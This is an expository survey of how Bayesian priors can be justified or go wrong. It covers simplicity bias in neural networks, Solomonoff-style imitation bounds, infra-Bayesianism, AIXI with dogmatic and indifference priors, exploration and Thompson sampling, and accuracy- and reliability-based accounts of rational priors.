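- On very complex targets, all of them did badly.

Even the weakly biased networks gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. With the strong bias, each such function has a probability of roughly $2^{-K}$, so the two effects cancel and no level of complexity dominates. With the weak bias, complex functions together hold most of the probability because there are so many of them. A prior can therefore give a function far more than the average probability and still leave the learner unable to find it from 64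 examples.

This is good evidence that the bias helps networks learn simple targets. It doesn't explain why targets outside the laboratory should be simple in the same sense, and Mingard and colleagues credit the bias and structured data together. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling the bias Occam's razor, as much of the literature does, hides this gap. In the classical theory, "simple" describes an inflexible class of rules, and a theorem links that inflexibility to success on new cases. In the newer explanations, it describes a single function, relative to some way of encoding functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem. A preference for functions that are short in some encoding is therefore a substantive assumption about the data and needs support like any other.

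They consider three ways to support the assumption of simplicity. The world might be simple in general, but this is a strong metaphysical claim. Inferring it from the success of networks would be circular if it is meant to explain that success. People might produce simple patterns when they collect and organise data. Or the assumption might hold in some fields and fail in others, and need a separate explanation in each. The last seems the safest starting point, because it leads researchers to ask where a given network's bias will cause it to fail.

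### When the mix of tasks changes

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* examines a related weakness in systems that learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture. Suppose a network trains on sequences from many tasks, where task $i$ appears with probability $w_i$. With perfect training, its predictions would match those of a Bayesian mixture with weights $w_i$. Real training is imperfect, so suppose the network's average loss is $\eta$ bits per sequence higher than the mixture's.

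On tasks drawn in the same proportions as in training, the shortfall hardly matters. The paper measures error as the sum, over a whole sequence, of the squared differences between the network's probabilities and the correct ones. The average extra error is at most about $0.69\,\eta$, but on a single rare task it can be as large as a constant times $\eta/w_i$.

Suppose an opening has probability $2^{-20}$ under the training mixture but always occurs in one particular task. If we replaced the network's next 10,000 predictions after that opening with coin flips, its loss would rise by at most 10,000 bits when the opening occurs, and by less than 0.01 bits on average over the mixture. In that one task, however, all 10,000 predictions would always be coin flips.

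The paper also covers changes between these extremes. If no task becomes more than $C$ times as common as it was in training, the average extra error is at most

$$\ln 2 \left(\sqrt{\log_2 C} + \sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2$$

compared with a mixture suited to the new proportions. For $\eta = 0.01$ bits, this gives the following limits.

| Largest increase in any task's share | Limit on the average extra error |
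|---|---|
| None | 0.007 |
| 1,000 times | 28 |
| 1,000,000 times | about 7,600 |

If a new task had no weight in training, no value of $C$ is large enough, so the theorem gives no limit. A network that learns from a finite sample may also give probability zero to possible events that happen to be missing from the sample.

These are worst-case bounds, and the construction with the rare opening may not resemble what training does to actual networks. Still, it shows that a good average score can't rule out terrible performance on rare tasks. The paper's remedy, which requires someone to identify the important rare tasks in advance, is to give them a fixed share $\lambda$ of the training sequences. This reduces the extra error on those tasks to the order of $\log(1/\lambda) + \eta/\lambda$.

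### A catch-all hypothesis

An agent who suspects that her list of hypotheses is incomplete can add "something else" to it. De Canson argues that humility requires such a catch-all. Critics object that nobody can justify a credence in a hypothesis with such obscure content, and de Canson replies that this is no harder than justifying other credences about the unobserved. The reply is plausible for the prior, since giving 1% to "something else" seems no more arbitrary than giving 49.5% to the hypothesis that a coin is fair. But the agent also needs a likelihood, and "something else" doesn't predict anything in particular.

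She could supply one by treating the catch-all as a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior over the biases. Suppose she gives the catch-all a probability of 1% and divides the rest equally between biases of 20% and 50%.

| Evidence | Credence in the catch-all |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| 8 heads in 10 tosses | 0.04 |
| 80 heads in 100 tosses | more than 0.999 |
| Heads and tails alternating for 100 tosses | 0.003 |

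The catch-all helps her when the coin lands heads 80% of the time. If heads and tails alternate, "something else" is the right answer, but her credence in it falls, because 50 heads in 100 tosses is more probable with a fair coin than with a coin of unknown bias. Once she gives the catch-all a likelihood, it becomes another definite hypothesis, and it too leaves some possibilities out.

### Adding hypotheses later

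People often think of new hypotheses partway through an inquiry. Philosophers call this awareness growth, and they disagree about how to represent it. On the expansion view, the agent adds a possibility that was not in her hypothesis space. On the refinement view, which de Canson defends, she divides a possibility that was already there, typically by separating the new hypothesis from the catch-all. In that case, the new hypothesis can start with no more probability than the catch-all had.

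On either view, the agent needs a rule other than conditionalization, because thinking of a new hypothesis is different from learning that something is true. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities should stay the same. This does not determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get.

Suppose the agent has seen 80 heads in 100 tosses when she first considers the hypothesis that the coin has an 80% chance of landing heads. She could ask what prior she would have given this hypothesis before the first toss, and then conditionalize on all the tosses. Even a prior of one in a thousand would be enough for her to favor it strongly over a fair coin, because it makes the tosses over 200 million times as probable.

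But she could also invent the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence she has just seen. The tosses are about $10^{30}$ times as probable under this hypothesis as under a fair coin, so if it too gets a prior of one in a thousand, it will end up more probable than every sensible rival. She has to remember that, before the first toss, she would have had no more reason to single out this sequence than any of about $10^{30}$ others. Adding hypotheses therefore works only if she can judge them as though she had not seen the data, even though the data prompted her to add them. The method also can't help until somebody thinks of the right hypothesis, a limit Putnam's scientist would have faced too.

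### Hypotheses about part of the world

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that cannot assume that their prior includes the true hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The set must be convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members. The agent judges each plan by its worst expected result over the set and picks the plan whose worst expected result is best.

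A hypothesis can then describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In the earlier example, the agent could adopt the hypothesis that even bits are 1 with probability 80%, while odd bits can take any values. The odd bits can't count against this hypothesis, because every pattern of odd bits is compatible with it.

Suppose someone offers her tickets that pay $1 if a particular bit is 1. She would buy a ticket on an even bit for 60 cents, because she expects to gain 20 cents under every distribution in the set. She would refuse a ticket on an odd bit at 40 cents, because in the worst case the bit is certain to be 0. A Bayesian who treated the odd bits as fair coin tosses would buy that ticket and expect to gain 10 cents. If only a third of the odd bits are 1, as in a case that Filan put to Kosoy, the Bayesian loses nearly 7 cents per ticket on average.

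Averaging over the set would give a single distribution and bring back the original problem. If the agent keeps the whole set, she is guaranteed an expected result at least as good as the worst case she calculated, as long as the true distribution is in the set. That condition is much easier to satisfy than having the exact truth on the list, but it is still an assumption. If the even-numbered bits turn out to be 1 only half the time, the guarantee for the 60-cent ticket fails.

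She can make the assumption safer by enlarging the set, but this makes her more cautious. Caution can make her miss good bets. If most odd bits were 1, for example, she would have profited from buying tickets on them. If the set contained every distribution, she would assume nothing about the bits and refuse every ticket that cost anything.

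## How a prior can stop an agent from gathering evidence against it

An agent who refuses every ticket can still learn from the bits as they come in. In many situations, though, an agent learns what an action leads to only by taking it, and her prior affects which actions she takes. So even if her prior gives the true hypothesis a positive probability, she may never collect the evidence that would raise that probability.

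### AIXI

The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, Hutter's reward-seeking agent with a universal prior. Its hypotheses, called environments, give probabilities for the next observation and reward (a number between 0 and 1), given the latest action and everything that happened before it. If $w(\nu)$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ in AIXI's mixture $\xi$, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward in $\nu$ of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), AIXI maximises

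$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi.$$

Later rewards count for less, and the scale is set so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though some may do better in particular environments.

### The dogmatic prior

Hutter and Jan Leike proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a universal prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI stick to a bad policy. Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers at each step. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.3 and the right lever always gives 0.8, but the policy is to always pull the left one.

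1. Start with any universal mixture $\xi$.
2. Define a punishing environment $\nu$. While the agent follows the policy, $\nu$ gives everything the same probability as $\xi$ does. From the first deviation onwards, it pays nothing for ever. The policy is computable, so $\nu$ is one of the environments that a universal prior has to cover anyway.
3. Choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and form the new mixture $\xi' = \tfrac12\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. It still gives every environment a positive weight, so it is universal too. (Its weights add up to less than 1, which the definition allows.)
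4. As long as the agent complies, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict its experience equally well. The posterior weight of $\nu$ therefore stays at
$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$
5. A deviation earns nothing if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.
6. AIXI therefore complies whenever it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from complying.

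For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the punishing environment $\nu$ has a weight of about 0.91, and AIXI expects a reward of at most about 0.09 from deviating. Once AIXI has learned that the left lever gives a reward of 0.3, it will keep pulling that lever for ever and lose 0.5 each time, even though a single pull of the right lever would refute $\nu$, which gives zero probability to any reward after a deviation. AIXI would have little to lose by trying the right lever only if it came to expect almost no reward from the left one.

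Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, reworked the construction in a way that makes it clearer what the agent can still learn. Every environment gets a twin that behaves identically until the agent first deviates from the prescribed policy, and then punishes it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the twins hold 0.9 of the weight and a deviation is worth at most 0.1. Evidence can shift weight from one environment to another, but while the agent complies, it changes the weights of each environment and its twin by the same factor. AIXI can therefore learn in detail how the left lever behaves without coming to expect any less punishment for pulling the right one.

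### Why a passive predictor recovers

Suppose somebody else pulls the levers and the agent only predicts the payouts. The dogmatic mixture for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with its weights rescaled to add up to 1, gives every sequence of payouts at least 1/11 of the probability that $\xi$ gives it, whichever levers the other person pulls. By the regret bound, the agent's total loss is at most $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits, more than it would have been with $\xi$. The agent might incur all of this extra loss on the first pull of the right lever, and it would then drop the punishing environment for good.

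| $\varepsilon$ | Weight on the punishing environment | Most that a deviation can be worth | Most that a passive predictor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 3.5 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.7 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |

The agent that pulls the levers itself gives up another 0.5 at every step, so its total loss has no limit. The invariance theorem has no counterpart for AIXI.

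AIXI can act badly even when it predicts accurately. The convergence theorem that Meulemans and colleagues restate applies to any policy, so if the prior covers the true environment, AIXI will come to predict accurately what follows the actions it takes, but it may never find out what would have followed the others. *Bad Universal Priors* gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, with a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI then averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. Because the rewards reveal the correct answers, AIXI comes to foresee that most of its answers will be wrong, but it still gives them.

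### The indifference prior

The same paper constructs another bad prior for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. With two possible actions, the reference machine reads the first $m$ bits of its random program, one per step, and each bit determines whether it keeps the agent's action or swaps it for the other. It then runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of the program with the resulting actions.

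AIXI predicts as if someone tossed a fair coin before every step to decide whether to switch the levers. Earlier tosses carry no information about the next one, so both levers always have the same expected reward. Every policy is therefore optimal, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties. The result holds only for the lifetime the designer had in mind, and it fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

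### A measure of intelligence that depends on the machine

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI maximises essentially this quantity, $V_\xi^\pi$, so it gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior as it does. *From AGI to ASI* still treats AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence in this sense.

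AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different universal prior. One can also choose a measure on which an ordinary AIXI scores badly. For example, the measure could put 99% of its weight on an environment that gives a reward of 0 for ever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and a reward of 1 for ever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. With a suitable reference machine, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

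Pareto optimality is a standard that doesn't involve weights. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. However, every policy meets it, including AIXI. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that gives the policy a reward of 1 at every step after the two first choose differently, and gives the rival nothing. A Legg-Hutter score is therefore informative only to someone who already accepts the reference machine behind it, and it can't help anyone choose that machine.

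### Whether only strange machines cause trouble

Defenders of AIXI can reply that nobody would choose such machines, and *Bad Universal Priors* itself calls them unnatural. But it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. One proposal mentioned earlier accepts a machine only if it and an ordinary machine can each emulate the other with a short program. This excludes the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because the prior's machine needs $m$ extra bits to emulate the ordinary one.

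Requiring short translations between the two machines doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the dogmatic machine needs only about four extra bits to emulate the ordinary one. To emulate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs a description of the policy, $\varepsilon$ and the ordinary machine itself, plus a fixed overhead. A simple policy such as "always pull left" has a short description, so a dogmatic prior for it can pass the test.

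AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, runs a program only after finding a formal proof that the program never overstates its expected reward. Leike describes a machine that prevents AIXItl from ever approving a program, even though it gives the same output as an ordinary machine on every input. While it runs, this machine also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, and it would report an impossibly high reward if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, it never will, but arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the required proofs don't exist.

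A prior that looks sensible can also make an agent stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two levers. One always pays 0.5, and the other pays nothing until some unknown step and then pays 1 from that step on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the second lever never paying and spreads the rest over the possible starting steps, with 1/4 on the first step, 1/12 on the second and so on. It values a reward 10% less for each step of delay.

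- At the outset, one try of the second lever is worth making. If the agent returns to the safe lever after a failure, its expected value is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 \approx 0.59$, compared with 0.5 for never trying.
- Suppose the agent tries the lever at step 100 and gets nothing. Its credence that the lever will never pay rises to 102/103. Any later try is worth at most $\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.46$, which is less than 0.5.

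The agent therefore never pulls the second lever again. If that lever starts paying at step 101, the agent will earn half of what it could from then on, while its credence that the lever pays at some point stays at about 1%. Laurent Orseau proved that every version of AIXI has this weakness in some computable environment, and called it the "good enough effect". A natural reference machine might rule out the worst priors, but it would not guarantee that AIXI tests the hypotheses that matter.

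### Exploring on purpose

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. One method, Thompson sampling, dates from a 1933 proposal for choosing between treatments or levers of unknown quality.

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the agent's current credences.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment, for long enough to cover nearly all of the reward the agent cares about.
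3. Update on what happened, and draw again.

With the dogmatic prior and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about one draw in eleven is an environment other than $\nu$. Eventually, the agent draws one in which the right lever is better, pulls that lever, and refutes $\nu$.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved a general guarantee. If $\mu$ is the true environment, $V_\mu^*$ is the highest value achievable from the agent's present position, and $V_\mu^T$ is the value of continuing with Thompson sampling, then

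$$E\left[V_\mu^* - V_\mu^T\right] \to 0$$

as time goes on. The theorem requires the prior to give the true environment a positive weight, but it doesn't matter how small that weight is or which reference machine determines it. In this respect, exploration does for an acting agent what dominance does for a predictor.

The guarantee is weaker than the regret bound. It comes with no rate, so a bad prior can delay success for any length of time. The agent can also keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become less and less likely. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows that an agent that explores more the more it expects to learn converges with probability 1, but only if it looks a bounded distance ahead. An agent can also take random actions at a fixed rate. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) shows that this brings a self-predicting variant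 of AIXI to within a margin of the best value, and the margin depends on the exploration rate.

Exploration can lose a lot of reward even when nothing dangerous can happen. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. An agent that discounts future rewards by 10% per step and maximises expected reward stays with the first lever, and over 100 pulls it loses 1 compared with someone who knew the best lever. Thompson sampling never draws an environment in which the first lever is best, so it tries the others. Leike and colleagues estimate that it loses about 50.

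### When one mistake is irreversible

The guarantee compares the agent with the best it can do from its current position, so an agent stuck in a trap, where every action gives zero reward, still satisfies it. A stricter standard compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the beginning, and requires the average shortfall per step to approach zero. No agent can meet that standard in every environment. Suppose that in one world the left lever leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right lever to 0 forever, and that in another world the levers are reversed. Whichever lever an agent pulls first, it will receive 0 forever in one of the two worlds.

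Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling meets the stricter standard if the environment is recoverable, which roughly means that an agent that has acted badly for a long time can switch to the best policy and get nearly as much reward from then on as if it had always followed that policy. They also assume that the agent's discounting is steady and that its planning horizon grows more slowly than time. An agent that only maximises expected reward, with no extra exploration, can learn to act optimally if it looks further and further ahead and its prior contains only certain simple environments in which it can always get back to any situation. Such a prior rules out the dogmatic construction because it gives no weight to eternal punishment, but it also assumes, before any evidence, that no mistake is permanent.

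Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption and consider any agent guaranteed to approach the best achievable value, with probability 1, in every computable environment. They prove that if no course of action in the true environment brings almost the maximum reward forever, then for any event, the agent will eventually either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

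The proof relies on hypotheses that are roughly the reverse of the dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent has tried something dangerous $n$ times and then stops. Some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen but would give the maximum reward forever after one more try. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is about 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

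As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question. The paper accordingly calls it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too great. This seems right, and it makes the dogmatic prior harder to judge. An agent that always complies has the same experiences whether or not the threatened punishment is real, and the only direct test would be disastrous if it were real. Extra exploration would free the agent from false threats, but it would also make the agent test real ones.

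Cohen and colleagues propose letting a mentor take the exploratory actions. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. This result assumes that Mentee's prior covers both the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that its planning horizon is bounded. Mentee can avoid a trap without ever having seen one, if the mentor knows to avoid it. But if the mentor has also always pulled the left lever, Mentee may never learn what reward the right one gives.

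## Choosing a prior by its results

An agent may be coherent even if her prior keeps her on the left lever forever, or if it is uniform over sequences of coin tosses and so prevents her from learning from them. Both priors seem wrong because of their results. If no prior is neutral, an agent might therefore choose hers by its results, such as the beliefs it would lead her to or how accurate it would make her.

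### Working back from posteriors

Lin compares conditionalization to a seesaw because it ties an agent's prior to her posteriors, so restricting either one also restricts the other. The agent imagines evidence she might receive, decides what she ought to believe if she received it, and rejects any prior that would not give her those beliefs after conditionalizing on that evidence. Lin calls this approach forward-looking Bayesianism.

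Suppose a scientist wants to know whether all ravens are black, and assumes that if any are not, she would eventually see one. Let $p^*$ be her prior credence that all ravens are black, and let $p_m$ be her credence that the first exception is the $m$-th raven she sees. After $n$ black ravens,

$$P(\text{all black} \mid n \text{ black}) = \frac{p^*}{1-(p_1+\dots+p_n)}.$$

Lin holds that the probability that all ravens are black should approach 1 as the number $n$ of black ravens observed grows. This rules out a prior $p^*$ of zero. If $p^*$ is 0.01 and the remaining 0.99 is divided among the $p_m$ so that each is half the one before, the probability reaches 0.91 after ten black ravens and more than 0.9999 after twenty.

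The requirement also excludes some priors with a substantial $p^*$. Suppose $p^*$ is 0.3 and the $p_m$ add up to only 0.4. The remaining 0.3 is credence that an exception will eventually turn up, but it isn't assigned to any particular point. However many black ravens the scientist sees, her credence that all are black never exceeds 1/2. Most Bayesians exclude such priors with a general rule that probabilities must add up even over infinitely many exclusive possibilities. De Finetti rejected that rule, but Lin can derive it for this case from the requirement of convergence.

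For coins, a natural requirement is that the probability of heads on the next toss should approach the observed frequency of heads. (Carnap proposed an "Axiom of Convergence" in 1963, to justify a form of induction that relies on counting cases.) After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses,

$$P(\text{heads next}) - \frac{h}{n} \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

The sequence-uniform prior fails because its prediction is always 1/2. If 80% of the tosses are heads, the gap between the prediction and the observed frequency stays at about 0.3 forever. Laplace's rule passes, since $(h+1)/(n+2)$ is always within $1/(n+2)$ of $h/n$. In Carnap's family of measures, every finite value of $\lambda$ passes.

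That includes a $\lambda$ of one billion. An agent with that prior who saw a thousand heads in a row would still give the next head a probability of only 0.5000005. Critics of long-run standards often quote Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. Lin replies that a huge sample is a thought experiment, and that nobody dismisses the brain in a vat for being unrealistic. If a scientist ought to be confident after seeing an enormous number of black ravens, then conditionalization already constrains her prior today. This answers the charge that the long run is irrelevant, but it doesn't help us choose between a $\lambda$ of two and a $\lambda$ of one billion. Lin allows that a standard could include the speed of convergence, though someone would then have to say what speed is reasonable. The choice of prior can matter a great deal in practice because, as Linnemann and Wüthrich point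 out, different priors often fail to converge in frontier research.

The frequency requirement can also be too strict. If heads and tails alternate, it requires the agent's predictions to approach 1/2, so it excludes any agent who notices the pattern and predicts accordingly. It suits only an agent who already assumes that the order of the tosses doesn't matter. Lin accepts that norms of convergence depend on an inquiry's background assumptions, and proposes that an agent aim for the highest standard of convergence achievable under those assumptions. But the assumption that order doesn't matter is already part of a prior.

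Lin's most ambitious example is fitting a curve to noisy data without assuming a particular form for the curve. Let $M_k$ be the model containing curves that are flat on each of $2^k$ equal intervals and can jump between them. When $k$ is large enough, some curve in $M_k$ will fit the data almost perfectly, including the noise. In 1998 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman studied priors that spread some probability throughout every $M_k$ and add up properly over infinite lists. They proved that for the posterior to concentrate around the true curve, whatever that curve is, the prior probabilities of $M_0, M_1, M_2, \ldots$ must fall faster than $1/2^k$, and even faster than $1/k!$.

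Lin sees this as the best hope for a Bayesian justification of Ockham's razor in such problems. Coherence alone allows the probabilities to fall as slowly as one likes, and a preference for flat priors works against the razor. However, the theorem only constrains how the probabilities fall eventually, so an agent could put 99% of her credence on $M_{1000}$ and let the probabilities plunge after that. Reweighting finitely many models changes their relative odds by at most a fixed factor, which enough data will overcome. So the theorem supports a preference for simplicity among sufficiently complex models, but not among the ones a scientist is likely to compare.

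It is also unclear when an agent could use these norms, since conditionalization forbids her to change her prior without new evidence. Lin answers that coherence doesn't require her to have a credence in every claim, so she can use the norms when she forms the credences she lacks. If she already has a complete but bad prior, Lin would not assume that conditionalization takes priority over every other norm. Even de Finetti and Savage told people to reassign their credences when they thought of a new theory.

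### Accuracy and attitudes to risk

Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, treats choosing a prior like choosing an action, except that only accuracy counts. He was inspired by an 1897 essay by William James, who held that people have two goals, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and may reasonably differ in how they weigh them. An agent without a prior has no probabilities with which to calculate expected accuracy, so Pettigrew extends a rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz.

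1. List the possible worlds, and work out how accurate a candidate prior would be in each.
2. Rank the worlds from the one where that prior does best to the one where it does worst.
3. Multiply its accuracy in the best world by a weight $\lambda_1$, in the second best by $\lambda_2$, and so on, then add up the results. The weights add up to 1 and express the agent's attitude to risk. A bold agent puts more weight on the good cases, and a cautious one puts more on the bad.
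4. Choose a prior with the highest total.

For the coin that is either fair or weighted, we can measure error by the squared difference between credence and truth. If an agent gives one of the two hypotheses a credence $p$ of at least 1/2, her best case is that this hypothesis is true, and her worst case is that it is false. With weight $\lambda_1$ on the best case and $1-\lambda_1$ on the worst, her error is $\lambda_1(1-p)^2 + (1-\lambda_1)p^2$, which is smallest at $p = \lambda_1$ as long as $\lambda_1$ is at least 1/2. If $\lambda_1 = 0.7$, she may be 70% confident that the coin is weighted or 70% confident that it is fair. If $\lambda_1$ is 1/2 or less, she has to give each hypothesis 1/2.

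The rule offers an attractive explanation of how people with no evidence can reasonably disagree, which is that they differ in how much error they will risk for a chance of being very accurate. Schwarz complains that Pettigrew's book leaves out the model of risk aversion that Schwarz considers better, which gives a low value to outcomes reached through a risky choice.

A cautious agent's prior still depends on how finely she partitions the possible worlds. Pettigrew considers a principle that would remove this dependence but doesn't think rationality requires it.

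Myrvold (2019) raised a different objection in *Learning is a Risky Business*. Pettigrew had derived the principle of indifference from an extreme aversion to epistemic risk, and Myrvold pointed out that the resulting credences make it impossible to learn from experience. Pettigrew illustrates the problem with an urn of four balls, of which either one or three are green and the rest purple. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. Two possible urns and four possible results make eight worlds, and a cautious agent gives each a probability of 1/8. A prior that satisfies the Principal Principle instead gives green a probability of 3/4 on each draw given the urn with three green balls, and 1/4 given the other.

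| | Equal probability for all eight worlds | Probabilities that match the chances |
|---|---|---|
| Three green balls, after one green draw | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second draw green, after one green draw | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Expected squared error, whichever urn it is | 0.875 | 0.805 |
| Weight on the two best cases | at most 1/4 | at least 9/16 |

The last row is awkward for Pettigrew. To learn from the draws in the ordinary way, an agent has to put more than half of her weight on the two best cases out of eight. If the urn has eight balls, of which one or seven are green, she has to put 49/64 of her weight on them. Her attitude to risk would therefore have to change with the contents of the urn, and Pettigrew doesn't think anyone can demand that.

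The third row provides one possible answer. Whichever urn is on the table, its chances imply that the second prior will probably be more accurate. Pettigrew thinks an agent can use this to defend a prior that learns, but he doesn't think it requires her to have one. Another answer is to apply the rule to the possible chances instead of the worlds. A cautious agent then chooses the prior in the second column. Pettigrew can't decide between the two versions of the rule and accepts both, so a prior that never learns is still rational. In the published book (2022), he defends this by pointing out that such priors are now only permitted, whereas the earlier theory required them.

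This answers Myrvold's objection as stated. But anyone who found the objection convincing probably thought that a rational agent must be able to learn, and Pettigrew denies that. The version that uses chances does let the agent learn, but only because somebody has already told it which chances are possible.

### Reliability

Beddor judges a prior by how accurate it tends to be in situations relevantly similar to the agent's own, whether or not the agent can tell how accurate it is. Suppose we score a credence as 1 minus its squared error, and a claim is true in three quarters of the similar situations. A credence of 0.5 in the claim averages 0.75, a credence of 0.9 averages 0.79, and a credence of 0.75 does best, averaging 0.81. Beddor counts a prior as justified only if its average score is high enough, and suggests that "high enough" means the highest average the agent is capable of.

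The best possible prior divides its probability equally among the similar worlds and gives none to the rest. Averaging accuracy over these worlds is the same as calculating expected accuracy with a uniform distribution over them. On the usual measures, expected accuracy calculated with any probability distribution is highest for that distribution itself, so the uniform prior has the highest average accuracy.

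This view brings back indifference, but the agent's actual surroundings determine the list of possibilities, which is the view's main advantage. Irrational Ira's cousin, who is 99% sure that the moon is made of green cheese, does badly because that belief is false in every similar world. An ordinary person whose surroundings contain no systematic deception can give deception a low prior probability without first refuting the sceptic.

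The standard objection is about a person whose experiences are just like ours but come from a demon. Her trust in her senses is unreliable, yet she seems no less reasonable than we are. Conversely, a kind demon might rearrange the universe so that Ira's beliefs are true. Beddor could reply that only worlds with normal conditions count as similar, and that demons are not normal, but leaves the matter open.

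A person can have a reliable prior without knowing that it is reliable, but choosing a prior for its reliability is harder, because an agent with no evidence doesn't know which worlds resemble hers. If the similar worlds include one for each possible sequence of tosses, the most reliable prior is the sequence-uniform one. One can avoid this result by counting some worlds as more similar than others and giving them more weight. Beddor notes that the most reliable prior then equals the weights. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to choosing a prior.

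Schwarz (2008) reaches the same difficulty by a different argument in *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*. If priors were rational just to the extent that they led to true beliefs, the ideal prior would be certain of every truth, and people with access to Wikipedia would be much more rational than the ancient Greeks. Schwarz therefore suggests that rational priors lead to the truth *robustly*, meaning they would also have done so if things had turned out differently.

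Schwarz rejects the idea that a prior is robustly truth-conducive if it does well in nearby worlds. Spacetime is curved in all of them, but it would still be irrational to believe in curved spacetime without evidence. And if the moon landings had been a hoax, people who believed so on our present evidence would have been lucky, not rational. He concludes that a prior must do well across the ways things could easily have turned out, as far as we can tell before any evidence. Which ways those are depends on our own priors, so a prior is robustly truth-conducive to the extent that it agrees with ours.

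When a commenter asked whether he really meant this, Schwarz said yes, but admitted that the position was peculiar and that he would be happy to do better. By the same test, the beings with the anti-inductive prior would approve of themselves. Hanson's pre-rationality condition also evaluates a prior using another distribution. Beddor's standard avoids the circle unless someone uses it to pick a prior before looking at the world.

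### Reasons, and what would surprise the agent

Perhaps a prior doesn't need to be justified by where it leads. De Canson argues that critics of subjective Bayesianism take for granted a "telic", or goal-based, view of justification, and that subjectivism is appealing on a rival view. Franz Dietrich and List supplement coherence differently, by allowing an agent to have reasons for her prior beliefs that are not evidence in the Bayesian sense. For example, she might give two outcomes the same probability because she sees no relevant difference between them. On an account like this, we can ask someone why she has her prior and expect an answer. But two people may recognise different reasons, and something further is needed to settle which of them is right.

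Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Testing for Priors*, starts from the more practical problem that people often can't tell which prior represents their beliefs. Statisticians who want to estimate a distribution of unknown shape need a prior with infinitely many settings, and nobody has an opinion about each one. People can more easily say what would surprise them. Someone with an oddly shaped coin from an unfamiliar country may have no view about its bias but would be astonished by an endless run of heads. Lopez-Wild turns such reactions into a prior in three steps.

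1. The agent writes a program that lists sequences she would find atypical, in stages $U_1, U_2, U_3, \ldots$. Each stage lies inside the one before and contains stranger sequences.
2. She keeps every prior that gives $U_n$ a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, for every $n$.
3. She chooses one of these priors.

Suppose stage $n$ contains the sequences that begin with $n+1$ identical tosses. The sequence-uniform prior passes, since it gives this stage exactly the limit, $2^{-n}$. A uniform prior over the coin's bias gives it $2/(n+2)$, which fails at the first stage because 2/3 exceeds the limit of 1/2. If stage $n$ instead requires $2^{n+1}$ identical tosses, both priors pass. The two programs single out the same sequences, all heads and all tails, but only the second permits the uniform prior over bias, which lets the agent learn from the tosses. Lopez-Wild says that the method doesn't require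 precise numerical credences, but in this example, choosing how quickly the required run grows amounts to saying how improbable a run of a given length is.

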